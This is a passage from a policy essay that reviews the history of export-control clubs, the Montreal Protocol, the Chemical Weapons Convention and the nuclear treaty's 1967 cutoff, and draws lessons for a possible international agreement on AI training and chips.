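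The members agreed in November 1993 to end COCOM, and it closed the following March after 44 years. The main reason was that the Soviet Union, their common enemy, no longer existed, but foreign competition also contributed because governments worried about their companies' sales. The US government had come to think that the embargo was holding back market reform in Russia and China, and some members thought that the United States dominated the club.

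### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. After the test, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, chose a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters over a large public conference, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Seven countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1975: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. They included nearly every state able to build nuclear weapons from scratch, as Hibbs notes in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017).

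Even with only seven members, the group had to accept weaker rules to reach consensus. France had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not want to join what might look like a cartel of nuclear "haves". Japan and West Germany would probably have stayed away if France had. Kissinger therefore promised the French that the group would act only by consensus, and its first rules went no further than France would accept. The United States and Canada wanted buyers to open all their nuclear activities to inspectors, a condition called *full-scope safeguards*. The group did not adopt that rule until 1992, the year France joined the treaty.

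The two superpowers cooperated well inside the group. Hibbs quotes a participant who recalled an understanding with the Soviets to keep politics out of the group. The two governments shared intelligence on South Africa's weapons programme, and Moscow cracked down on officials in Ukraine who were exporting heavy water in batches just under the one tonne that would have triggered controls. Developers might evade a compute threshold in an AI agreement in the same way, by splitting up training runs or keeping them just below the limit.

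The group's rules could not stop a country from developing the technology itself, as the US official George Vest acknowledged in an early assessment. Several former customers became suppliers, and the group admitted most of them. In 1974 Canada's foreign minister asked Kissinger what they should tell the Argentines, who also wanted nuclear energy. By June 1993 the group had 29 members, with applications pending from Argentina and South Africa, according to Nonproarchive's *Page 91 from FCO 177-1350* (2023), a description of a British Foreign Office file. Argentina joined in the 1990s, and an Argentine diplomat, Rafael Grossi, later chaired the group. Brazil also joined in the 1990s and China in 2004, and the group now has 48 members.

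### The exception for India and the sales to Pakistan

In 2005 the United States and India announced plans to negotiate an agreement on civilian nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule blocked this trade because India had nuclear weapons and would not accept inspections at all its nuclear sites. The United States first considered asking the group's members to set conditions for India to meet. Instead the United States, France and Russia, all of which hoped to sell India reactors, insisted on an unconditional exception for India alone. The United States pressed the doubtful governments to accept it, and the group agreed by consensus in September 2008.

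Supporters of the exception for India argued that the country was too big and important to ignore, while opponents said that the group was betraying the treaty for reasons that had little to do with nonproliferation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016). Some of the strongest objections came from Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which have small nuclear industries and no nuclear power plants. An official from a reactor-exporting country told Hibbs that a few of the newer members were "not real nuclear suppliers". Enlargement had brought in governments that wanted stricter rules than the large exporters did, and these governments delayed the exception but did not prevent it.

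China announced in 2010 that it would build two more reactors in Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons and refused full inspections. China said that an agreement from before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group covered the sale. The United States disputed this, but the group took no action. *The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2011) reports that some participants at a 2011 workshop thought the small amount of trade that might be stopped did not justify the long negotiation needed to settle conditions for a Pakistani exception. China has since blocked India's application to join the group, partly because of its rivalry with India.

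These sales went to two countries that already had nuclear weapons, and inspectors could still monitor the reactors, so the sales did not show that the group had collapsed. In interviews for Hibbs' 2017 article, officials were broadly confident that no supplier in the group would knowingly approve an export to a country trying to build a bomb. The members had made exceptions for favoured partners, but they had probably kept to their most important rule, which was not to help new countries get the bomb.

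Abdul Qadeer Khan's network did more to spread nuclear weapons technology. Khan, a Pakistani scientist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It operated through private brokers and workshops in several countries, including some members of the suppliers' group, until Western governments intercepted a shipment to Libya in 2003. The suppliers had failed to keep enrichment technology from Pakistan, which then became a source for three more countries.

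### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Its strictest rule covers any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members refuse by default to export these, and they do not sell factories for making them at all. According to *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018), the weight is that of a fairly crude nuclear weapon, and the distance is the shortest over which negotiators expected anyone to use one. The regime had 25 members within ten years and has 35 today.

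Supporters' favourite example of the regime's success is the Condor II, a missile with a planned range of about 600 miles (Los Angeles Times, 1993) that Argentina was developing with money from Egypt and Iraq. Much of the technology came from companies in France, Italy and West Germany, whose governments all joined the regime. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, the regime's controls and a breakdown in funding cut the project's supply of expertise and money. The United States also offered Argentina computer and nuclear technology if it gave up the missile. The Condor II never flew, and Argentina abandoned it in the early 1990s.

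The Condor case supports the view that suppliers can stop a programme that depends on them, but it is hard to tell how much they contributed because Egypt and Iraq had withdrawn and the military government that began the project had fallen. An article published by the Arms Control Association calls the regime's achievements "minimal at best and dubious at worst" and treats the embargo as only a contributing factor even in the best cases. Spector agrees that outside events helped almost every time but gives the regime more credit, arguing that the shared standard let diplomats take advantage of a change of government or the end of a war.

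Spector also counts Taiwan, Brazil and South Africa among his successes. All three ended missile or rocket programmes in the 1990s. The evidence for all the successes is case histories, which cannot show what would have happened without controls. The countries that gave up were mostly trying to improve relations with the West, so they might have given up anyway. Those that kept building, such as Iran, North Korea and Pakistan, felt more threatened and had other suppliers. It is hard to separate the effect of feeling threatened from that of having other suppliers, because countries on bad terms with the West also had the most reason to look for suppliers elsewhere.

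### China, North Korea and the drones

China never joined the regime. It promised to stop exporting missiles in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, yet Chinese companies kept selling missile technology to Iran, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria. US officials have usually blamed weak enforcement of China's own rules rather than a deliberate policy. Doubts about that enforcement have kept China's application for membership on hold.

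North Korea also became a supplier. Iran probably based its Khorramshahr missile on a North Korean design that had Soviet origins. The two countries work together in secret, and export controls by the regime's members can do little to stop them. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* argues that stricter enforcement by members would mainly raise the profits of suppliers outside the regime.

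The regime also lets countries adopt its rules without joining. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* lists Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as formal adherents. This arrangement extends the rules to more exporters without adding to the governments that must agree. But these four were never likely to sell long-range missiles, and China's less formal promises had little effect on its companies for years.

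Cruise missiles spread despite the controls, from three countries in 1987 to 23 countries and one armed group by 2021, according to *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021). Drones caused a more direct conflict because the regime's founders had put large ones under the same rule as missiles. The United States has exported drones of that size to fellow members, including France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. China, which is outside the regime, has exported them too, as has the United Arab Emirates, according to press and expert reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The United Arab Emirates denies making or exporting such drones.

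In 2017 the United States began asking the other members to relax the rule. In 2020 it decided, without their agreement, to treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as less sensitive. In September 2025 it went further and said it would review drone sales much as it reviews sales of crewed fighter aircraft. An American official said the new policy would make the United States the leading drone supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China" (Kuramitsu 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). Another American rule eased drone exports in August 2026, partly because buyers could now get some of the controlled items anywhere, according to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*.

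Of the cases here, the drone rule best fits Horowitz and Kahn's account of how a cartel fails, because outsiders began to sell what members would not and the most powerful member stopped restraining its own sales. The loss to security may be modest, since RAND studies in 2014 and 2018 played down the risk that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles. But Vann Van Diepen, a former US official, warned in 2018 that members could later use the same reasoning to relax controls on missiles with conventional warheads.

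### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Thirty-three governments founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996 as COCOM's successor, to coordinate exports of conventional arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. It has 42 members, according to *General Debate Statement* by the head of its secretariat (Molnár, 2026).

The founders argued for more than a year about whether to admit Russia, which had agreed to sell submarines, tanks and aircraft to Iran. The United States reportedly wanted to start without Russia. European governments thought the new club would be neither effective nor legitimate without it, and the United States gave way in 1995. According to one report that Lipson cites, Russia then nearly caused the negotiations to fail by insisting on using other members' refusals to sell as leads for its own sales.

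Unlike COCOM's members, Wassenaar's members cannot veto one another's exports. The most a government must do when it approves a sale is notify, within 60 days, any member that has refused an essentially identical sale in the past three years. Lipson links these weaker rules to Wassenaar's larger membership and wider scope.

Each member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can still block changes to its control list, and Russia has used that power against several proposed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The other members can't expel Russia, because there is no procedure for expulsion and any attempt would need Russia's own vote. Adding a new technology to the list can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Russia has also kept Montenegro out, according to a Montenegrin government document described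 in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

Other members have responded by acting outside the club. In 2024, France, the United Kingdom, Japan, the Netherlands and others adopted their own controls on items such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. That September, the United States began exempting countries with equivalent controls from some of its licensing requirements. Eleven countries qualified for at least some of the 24 technologies covered. In 2025, more states and the European Union adopted controls that Russia had blocked, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls* from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

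Russia's veto has done less harm than it might have, because governments could still adopt blocked proposals through the national laws that had always put Wassenaar's control lists into effect. Wassenaar still updated its lists in December 2025, and non-members such as Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar ones. But the new controls differ from country to country. Within the European Union, for example, a company can move goods freely from a country that controls their export to one that might not, then export them from there.

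### Delay and the incentive to build a rival supply

A few years' delay can be decisive if a government's reasons for wanting a weapon fade in the meantime. Argentina began the Condor II missile under a military government that had just lost a war to Britain. Over the next decade, the country returned to civilian rule and its relations with Brazil improved, and it has not tried to build such a missile since. A delay in acquiring AI is less likely to have this effect, because governments and companies will still want it for ordinary business.

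Refusing to sell can also help create a competitor. In a hypothetical case, a club refuses to sell a machine to a large country. The country's factories have to buy domestic machines, so its engineers get steady customers and master the technology in 10 years. They would have needed 20 if the factories could have imported the machine. The refusal keeps the machine from the country for 10 years, but it also lets the country start selling to others 10 years sooner.

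The refusal gains the club 10 years if the large country itself is the danger. But if the club worries more about the 30 smaller countries that would buy from the large country, it may lose 10 years of control over them by refusing. An AI agreement could have both aims at once. American chip controls are meant to slow China, but a later agreement might need China's help to keep chips from everyone else.

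The history of the clubs doesn't establish how large this effect is. The Soviet Union copied Western computers and weapons on a large scale but never seriously rivalled COCOM's members as a seller of advanced technology. Missile controls hampered India's rocket programme in the 1990s, and India has since tested a missile with a range of at least 3,500 kilometres, but it has not become a major exporter of such weapons. The drone market is better evidence that refusing to sell helps competitors, although the American restrictions there applied to foreign customers, who could buy from China instead.

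### Admitting newcomers or keeping them out

The four clubs held together for decades before they reached a clear turning point.

| Club | Members at the start and latest count | Turning point | Years after founding |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM | 7, then 17 | Closure after the Soviet collapse, 1994 | 44 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7, then 48 | Exception for India, 2008 | 33 |
| MTCR | 7, then 35 | American change to the drone rule, 2020 | 33 |
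| Wassenaar Arrangement | 33, then 42 | Blocked additions after Russia's invasion, 2022 | 26 |

The goods themselves often escaped control sooner. Toshiba Machine first sold restricted machine tools to the Soviet Union about 30 years after COCOM's founding, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons 23 years after the nuclear suppliers first met. Chipmaking equipment may be about as hard to copy as the goods in the table, but no club can expect to control AI models for decades if developers publish the weights.

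China offers a rough test of whether admitting a supplier restrains it, because China joined the nuclear club but not the missile club. After joining the nuclear club, it sold Pakistan power reactors that most other members thought broke the rules. It also let its companies sell missile technology to five countries, including Iran and North Korea. This suggests that membership restrained China somewhat, though it also gave China the veto it has used to block India's admission. The comparison is weak because reactors are much easier to monitor than missile parts, and Chinese companies' missile sales began well before China joined the nuclear club.

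Membership in an export-control club works better as a reward before a country joins than as a restraint afterwards. Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic decided to destroy old missiles partly to get into the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), and the United States made South Africa end its space-rocket programme before supporting its entry. But members admitted Brazil, Ukraine and South Korea without making them give up their offensive missile programmes. Once a country was in, the others could no longer threaten to keep it out, and expelling it was practically impossible.

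Excluding a newcomer made sense when it had little to sell or when, like the neutral countries around COCOM, it would cooperate without a vote. Exclusion worked badly with a large supplier such as China. Admission worked best with the Soviet Union in the nuclear group. COCOM existed to restrain the Soviet Union, but Moscow and Washington wanted to refuse many of the same nuclear buyers. If Huawei one day has advanced chips to spare, a chip suppliers' club would have to decide whether to admit China, and the result would depend heavily on whether Beijing and Washington wanted to refuse the same customers.

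## The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Two agreements on dangerous chemicals cover nearly every state in the world, whereas none of the four export-control clubs has ever had more than 48 members. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phase out gases that damage the ozone layer. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, they give up chemical weapons. The Montreal Protocol seems to support the idea that a deal is easiest while few firms make the dangerous product. The Chemical Weapons Convention is harder to fit to that idea, because few states owned the weapons but thousands of factories could have made them or their ingredients.

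| Agreement | Who or what | At signature | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | States | 24 signed in 1987 | 198 parties |
| Montreal | Leading makers of the gases | 13 firms, in a joint testing programme | 17 firms by the mid-1990s, plus growing output in China and India |
| Montreal | Users | Industries in nearly every country | The same industries, mostly using other chemicals |
| Chemical weapons | States | 130 signed in January 1993 | 193 parties |
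| Chemical weapons | States admitting to a stockpile | 2 | 8, which have destroyed all they declared |
| Chemical weapons | Plants handling relevant chemicals | Thousands | 5,502 in 80 states |

### Few makers and many users

The main gases were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which firms used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

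*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont had more than half of US CFC production capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's. Its share of world output was still 20–25% when it came out in favour of limits, according to the newsletter writer Peter Montague. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) contrasts the small group of large producers with their customers, who ranged from refrigerator repair shops to electronics manufacturers and were too varied to act together. Within months of the treaty's signing, thirteen producers began jointly testing substitutes, research that governments never seriously considered doing themselves.

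CFC production had already started to spread. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) lists four companies making CFCs in India and Argentina. By the late 1990s, when rich countries had almost stopped making them, China was the largest producer.

### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont spent the 1970s fighting CFC regulation and lost. American consumers turned against spray cans containing CFCs, and the US government then banned most of them, while European governments did not. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result and were left with idle factories and flat prices.

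DuPont had identified possible substitutes, but it expected them to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, and nobody would buy them while CFCs were available. In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. The following year DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would seriously deplete the ozone layer, and its managers feared strict American rules. In September 1986 the company endorsed international limits. A worldwide cap would create a market for the substitutes, and DuPont expected its research to give it an advantage in that market.

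European companies suspected that DuPont had already made a technical breakthrough. They also had more to lose. Supply of the two main CFCs in the European Community was about 300,000 tonnes in 1981, only 8% less than in 1976, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985). The companies accepted a limit on world production only if it left room for growth, and France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the talks. The US Environmental Protection Agency said that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine from building up.

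The governments agreed to a 50% cut by the end of the century. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported an industry estimate that the cut would cost the United States at least $1 billion. Forty-six nations adopted the text, but only 24 signed it that year, according to ACHR News' *The 1990s*.

Having few producers clearly helped here. When DuPont changed sides, it ended the industry's common position, which a company with 1% of the market could not have done. But DuPont changed sides because it expected to profit from the ban. If the few producers had all been in Atochem's position, their small number would have made it easier to organise against the treaty.

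### How a trade ban makes joining pay

From 1990, Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol barred members from importing CFCs from states outside the treaty, and from 1993 it barred them from exporting CFCs to those states. Members later stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those states. A state outside the treaty was exempt if it showed that it was keeping to the treaty's limits. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* credits the ban with removing the competitive advantage of staying out.

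Scott Barrett, cited earlier on coalition size, explains how such a ban can change a government's choice. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that each of 50 equal states is better off by 2.5 if it stays out of a treaty. Suppose also that trade between any two states is worth 0.1 to each, and that members refuse to trade with outsiders. A state that joins keeps its trade with members but loses its trade with outsiders.

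| Other states already in | Trade if it joins | Trade if it stays out | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.9 | −7.4 |
| 24 | 2.4 | 2.5 | −2.6 |
| 37 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 38 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 49 | 4.9 | 0 | 2.4 |

Once 38 states have joined the treaty, the rest want to join and no member wants to leave. A state does better outside if fewer than 37 others have joined, so a treaty that starts too small will collapse. If 24 or fewer others have joined, the trade ban makes joining less attractive than it would be with no ban, because a state that joins loses more trade than it keeps. A payment of 1 to each state that joins would lower the tipping point from 37 other members to 32.

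States trade in very unequal amounts, so the tipping point depends more on the members' share of the market than on their number. The Montreal Protocol could enter into force only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption. Its members therefore made up most of the market from the first day, and any state deciding later whether to join had to take that into account.

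### Paying China and India

A trade ban has less effect on a country that makes its own CFCs and sells them mostly at home. China and India were in that position, and both stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the remedy. If both had put a CFC refrigerator in every home, they could have undone much of what the treaty's members achieved.

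In 1990 the members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer members' extra costs of complying, such as the cost of refitting a refrigerator factory. The budget for the first three years was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Like other developing countries, they also got a ten-year delay before their limits began. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

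In 1999 the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end their CFC production. It paid in yearly instalments, after auditors confirmed that output had fallen as promised. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion of projects, which is very little for a treaty that covers the whole world.

The Montreal Protocol paid new CFC producers to stop. It could afford to because stopping was cheap. A Chinese factory could switch to another refrigerant and keep selling refrigerators.

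### The return of CFC-11

By 2010 production of CFC-11, used mainly to make foam, should have ended except for a few exempt uses. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount in the air was falling only half as fast as before. They calculated that emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, higher than before. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades, but leaks alone could not easily explain an increase, so somebody was probably making it again.

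Monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma had recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind blew from China. In a 2019 paper cited by Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used weather models to trace the gas to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The region emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That rise was at least 40–60% of the global increase. Nobody has firmly located the rest, partly because most of the world is too far from a suitable station.

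The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found eight companies in four Chinese provinces using CFC-11 to make foam. Based on what people in the industry told it, the group estimated that up to 70% of the country's rigid foam involved the gas, according to Climate Home News. The Chinese government began inspecting factories and closing illegal producers. Global CFC-11 emissions fell from about 69,000 tonnes in 2018 to about 52,000 in 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their pre-2013 level.

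The episode is somewhat encouraging about enforcement. Outsiders caught the violation without entering China, but it took them about five years, and they were lucky to have two stations downwind. The treaty also survived because the ozone layer is not a weakest-link good, which a single violator could ruin. CFC-11 emissions peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s. The extra Chinese emissions were about a fiftieth of that and slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery.

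### Eight arsenals and thousands of plants

When the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, only the United States and Russia admitted to having stockpiles. Eight states eventually declared them: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and one that insists on anonymity, widely believed to be South Korea. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, reports that the eight had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by July 2023, including about 70,500 tonnes of the most dangerous category (OPCW, 2025).

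Many ordinary chemical plants could produce a poison gas or its ingredients, so the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or *schedules*, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A fourth group covers other plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals.

| Group | Examples | Sites open to inspection | Share inspected in 2024 | Exports to non-members |
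|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: hardly any peaceful use | Sarin, VX, ricin | 28 | 39% | Banned |
| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 229 | 18% | Banned since 2000 |
| Schedule 3: made in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 374 | 3% | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies the use |
| Other organic chemical plants | Many ordinary factories | 4,441 | 3% | No special limit |

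Companies report to their own government, which reports to the OPCW. Britain, for example, must declare the past year's activity within 90 days of the year's end and the coming year's planned Schedule 1 activity at least 90 days before that year begins, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Inspectors then visit a sample of sites to check the declarations. Any member can also demand a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site in another member state, but none had done so by the end of 2024.

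Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention is limited. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would take 32 years to visit every plant in the fourth group. Of the 102 states that declared their past activity in 2024, only 76 met the deadline. When one member sells a listed chemical to another, both should report it, but the records showed discrepancies in 567 of the 807 larger transfers. Most of these discrepancies are probably clerical, but having so many would make it easier for a government to hide a purchase.

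OPCW inspectors made 200 industry visits in 2025. They plan 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027, which would return visits to their 2019 level. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) warns that travel costs and poor security could prevent even the 2026 visits.

The chemical industry supported this scheme. The same American trade association that had collected the CFC figures helped negotiators design the inspections and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997. Its members did not want to be associated with poison gas. They also estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, because countries in the treaty would stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them. The restriction on trade with non-members thus helped bring one of the world's largest chemical exporters into the treaty, which the Senate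 approved five days before it entered into force.

### Syria, Russia and Aum Shinrikyo

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under American and Russian pressure, to avoid Western air strikes (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, kept others secret and went on using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators have concluded, for example, that a Syrian helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

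Inspectors began to learn how much of its chemical weapons programme Syria had hidden only after its government fell in December 2024. More than 100 places may have been part of the programme. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but someone had removed them a month earlier and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. Things have since improved. Syria regained its vote at the OPCW in July 2026, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

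Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The next year someone attacked a former Russian spy with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists can also synthesise. Russia denies both accusations. The OPCW has also confirmed tear gas, which the treaty forbids in warfare, in samples from battlefields in Ukraine. The OPCW has a standing mandate to identify those responsible for chemical attacks only in Syria.

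The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo built its own sarin plant and released the gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. This was not strictly a failure of the Chemical Weapons Convention, because Japan had signed it but it was not yet in force. Inspections of declared factories would probably have missed the plant anyway. Such groups could still get chemical weapons after the treaty took effect. The OPCW concluded that Islamic State fighters had fired mustard gas into the Syrian town of Marea in 2015.

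These failures are serious, but no member has left the treaty because of them. A government that learns Syria has hidden some sarin gains little safety by making its own. But if one hidden AI programme could cause a global catastrophe, an agreement that allowed even one violation like Syria's would have failed in its main purpose.

### Did it matter that there were few producers?

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers more than 5,000 plants in 80 states, so a worldwide agreement can be reached even when there are many producers. The number of possessors seems to matter more, since only eight states had chemical weapons to give up. Under both treaties, most states had little to lose by joining. A country with no chemical weapons had to accept some paperwork and occasional inspections, and under the Montreal Protocol a poor country with CFC factories got money to convert them.

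The number of members is a poor measure of a treaty's success. Nearly every state also joined the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, under which rich countries promised to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. But China and India accepted no limits, and the United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified it. The treaty had no trade ban and no way to make the main emitters take part.

Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes the United States' different decisions on the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols to their expected costs and benefits for the country. The government estimated, in 1985 dollars, that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. For Kyoto, Sunstein uses estimates of $325 billion in costs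 and $12 billion in benefits. On these figures, the United States had a reason to give up CFCs on its own, regardless of how many producers there were worldwide.

Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer, distrusts the cost-benefit method and thinks Sunstein plays down how different ozone depletion and climate change are. Magraw (2008) points out that a much broader range of activities causes climate change. This partly restores the argument about numbers, because a few chemical companies could replace CFCs for everybody, but no small group of companies could do the same for coal, oil and gas. Even so, whether a replacement exists matters as much to the argument as how many firms make the product.

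*Prisoners to me, me, me*, in Times Higher Education, summarises Barrett's longer list of reasons for Montreal's success: large gains in public health, modest costs for industrial countries, compensation for developing ones, and trade sanctions. The list does not include the number of producers. The small number probably made the negotiations quicker and the industry's change of position more sudden, but the evidence that it made the treaty possible is weak. Two or three treaties are too few to separate its effect cleanly from the other causes.

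### Which of these conditions AI has

An AI agreement would lack the Montreal Protocol's greatest advantage, a cheap substitute for the restricted product. Under a training cap, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could sell them a harmless replacement for the more capable models that the cap forbids. It is hard to see which developer would support such a cap as DuPont came to support limits on CFCs. The most likely candidate is a company that expects to meet strict safety rules better than its rivals, but it would favour rules on how to train powerful models over a ban on training them.

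AI also has far more military value than the chemical weapons that governments agreed to give up in 1993. Gas is unreliable in the wind, and troops with masks and suits can survive it. The United States and Russia still had nuclear weapons to deter each other after giving up chemical weapons, but neither has anything that would make up for falling behind in AI.

Verifying an AI agreement would be more like verifying the Chemical Weapons Convention than the Montreal Protocol. CFC-11 mixes into the atmosphere, so a station in South Korea can detect emissions from a factory in Shandong. A training run releases nothing comparable, and satellites can miss smaller data centres. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, as they visit declared chemical plants, and there would be far fewer large data centres than chemical plants to visit. They would still have trouble with undeclared sites, as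 chemical weapons inspectors did in Syria.

Whether a country would gain by acting alone depends on what its government believes. A government that thinks its own companies are likely to build something uncontrollable has a reason to stop them whatever other countries do, but one that fears a rival's AI more than its own does not. No estimate of the benefits has the authority that the EPA's had in 1987.

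Trade measures are the one tool that an AI agreement could borrow from the Montreal Protocol almost unchanged, as long as its members make nearly all the advanced chips. States outside the agreement would lose access to those chips, just as states outside the Protocol lost access to CFCs. This would work best on states with no supplier of their own. It would have little effect on a large country with its own chip industry, which would want compensation for joining, as China and India did in 1990. Under the Protocol, paying for new refrigerator factories cost a few hundred million dollars. An AI agreement would have to compensate countries for models they gave up building, and nobody has worked out what those would be worth.

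## Cutoff dates, grandfathering and phased obligations

Negotiators can also make a treaty easier to join by giving some states better terms than others. A *cutoff date* determines which states belong to a privileged group, based on what each had done by that day. *Grandfathering* lets those who already have something keep it, even though nobody may acquire a new one. A *phased obligation* starts later or is lighter at first for some parties than for others.

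Suppose a treaty bans training AI models above some amount of compute. With a cutoff date, only states that had trained such a model by 2026 could ever train more. With grandfathering, nobody could train another, but owners could keep running the ones they had. With a phased obligation, poorer states might get five more years before the ban applied to them.

A cutoff date wins over the strongest states, which could otherwise wreck the agreement, but it gives all other states a permanently lower rank. Grandfathering usually causes less resentment because the advantage fades as old assets go out of date, though the dangerous ones remain in use until then. A phased obligation attracts states that are behind, but it leaves them free to do harm during the delay.

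### The 1967 line in the nuclear treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. They could keep their weapons and did not have to accept inspections. China gained this status without taking part in the negotiations and did not join the treaty until 1992.

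The cutoff had already passed when the United States and the Soviet Union introduced identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967 (Arms Control Association, *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*). No new country tested a device between China in 1964 and India in 1974, so a cutoff in July 1968, when the treaty opened for signature, would have produced the same five nuclear-weapon states. The earlier date meant that no state could gain by rushing to test a device before the signing.

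A state that first tested a nuclear weapon after the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff can be recognized as a nuclear-weapon state only if the treaty is amended. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so any of the five can block a sixth. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, the UN Security Council declared in *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security* that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state. It urged both to join the treaty without conditions, which would have meant giving up their weapons. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, including the 1967 cutoff.

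India refused to sign the NPT, calling it discriminatory. The secret memo *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'* (1968) lists the government's public objections: the treaty did not stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons, had no proper link to disarmament, hampered peaceful nuclear work in other countries, and imposed inspections only on states without nuclear weapons. Husain admitted to colleagues that the first of these arguments was "purely tactical".

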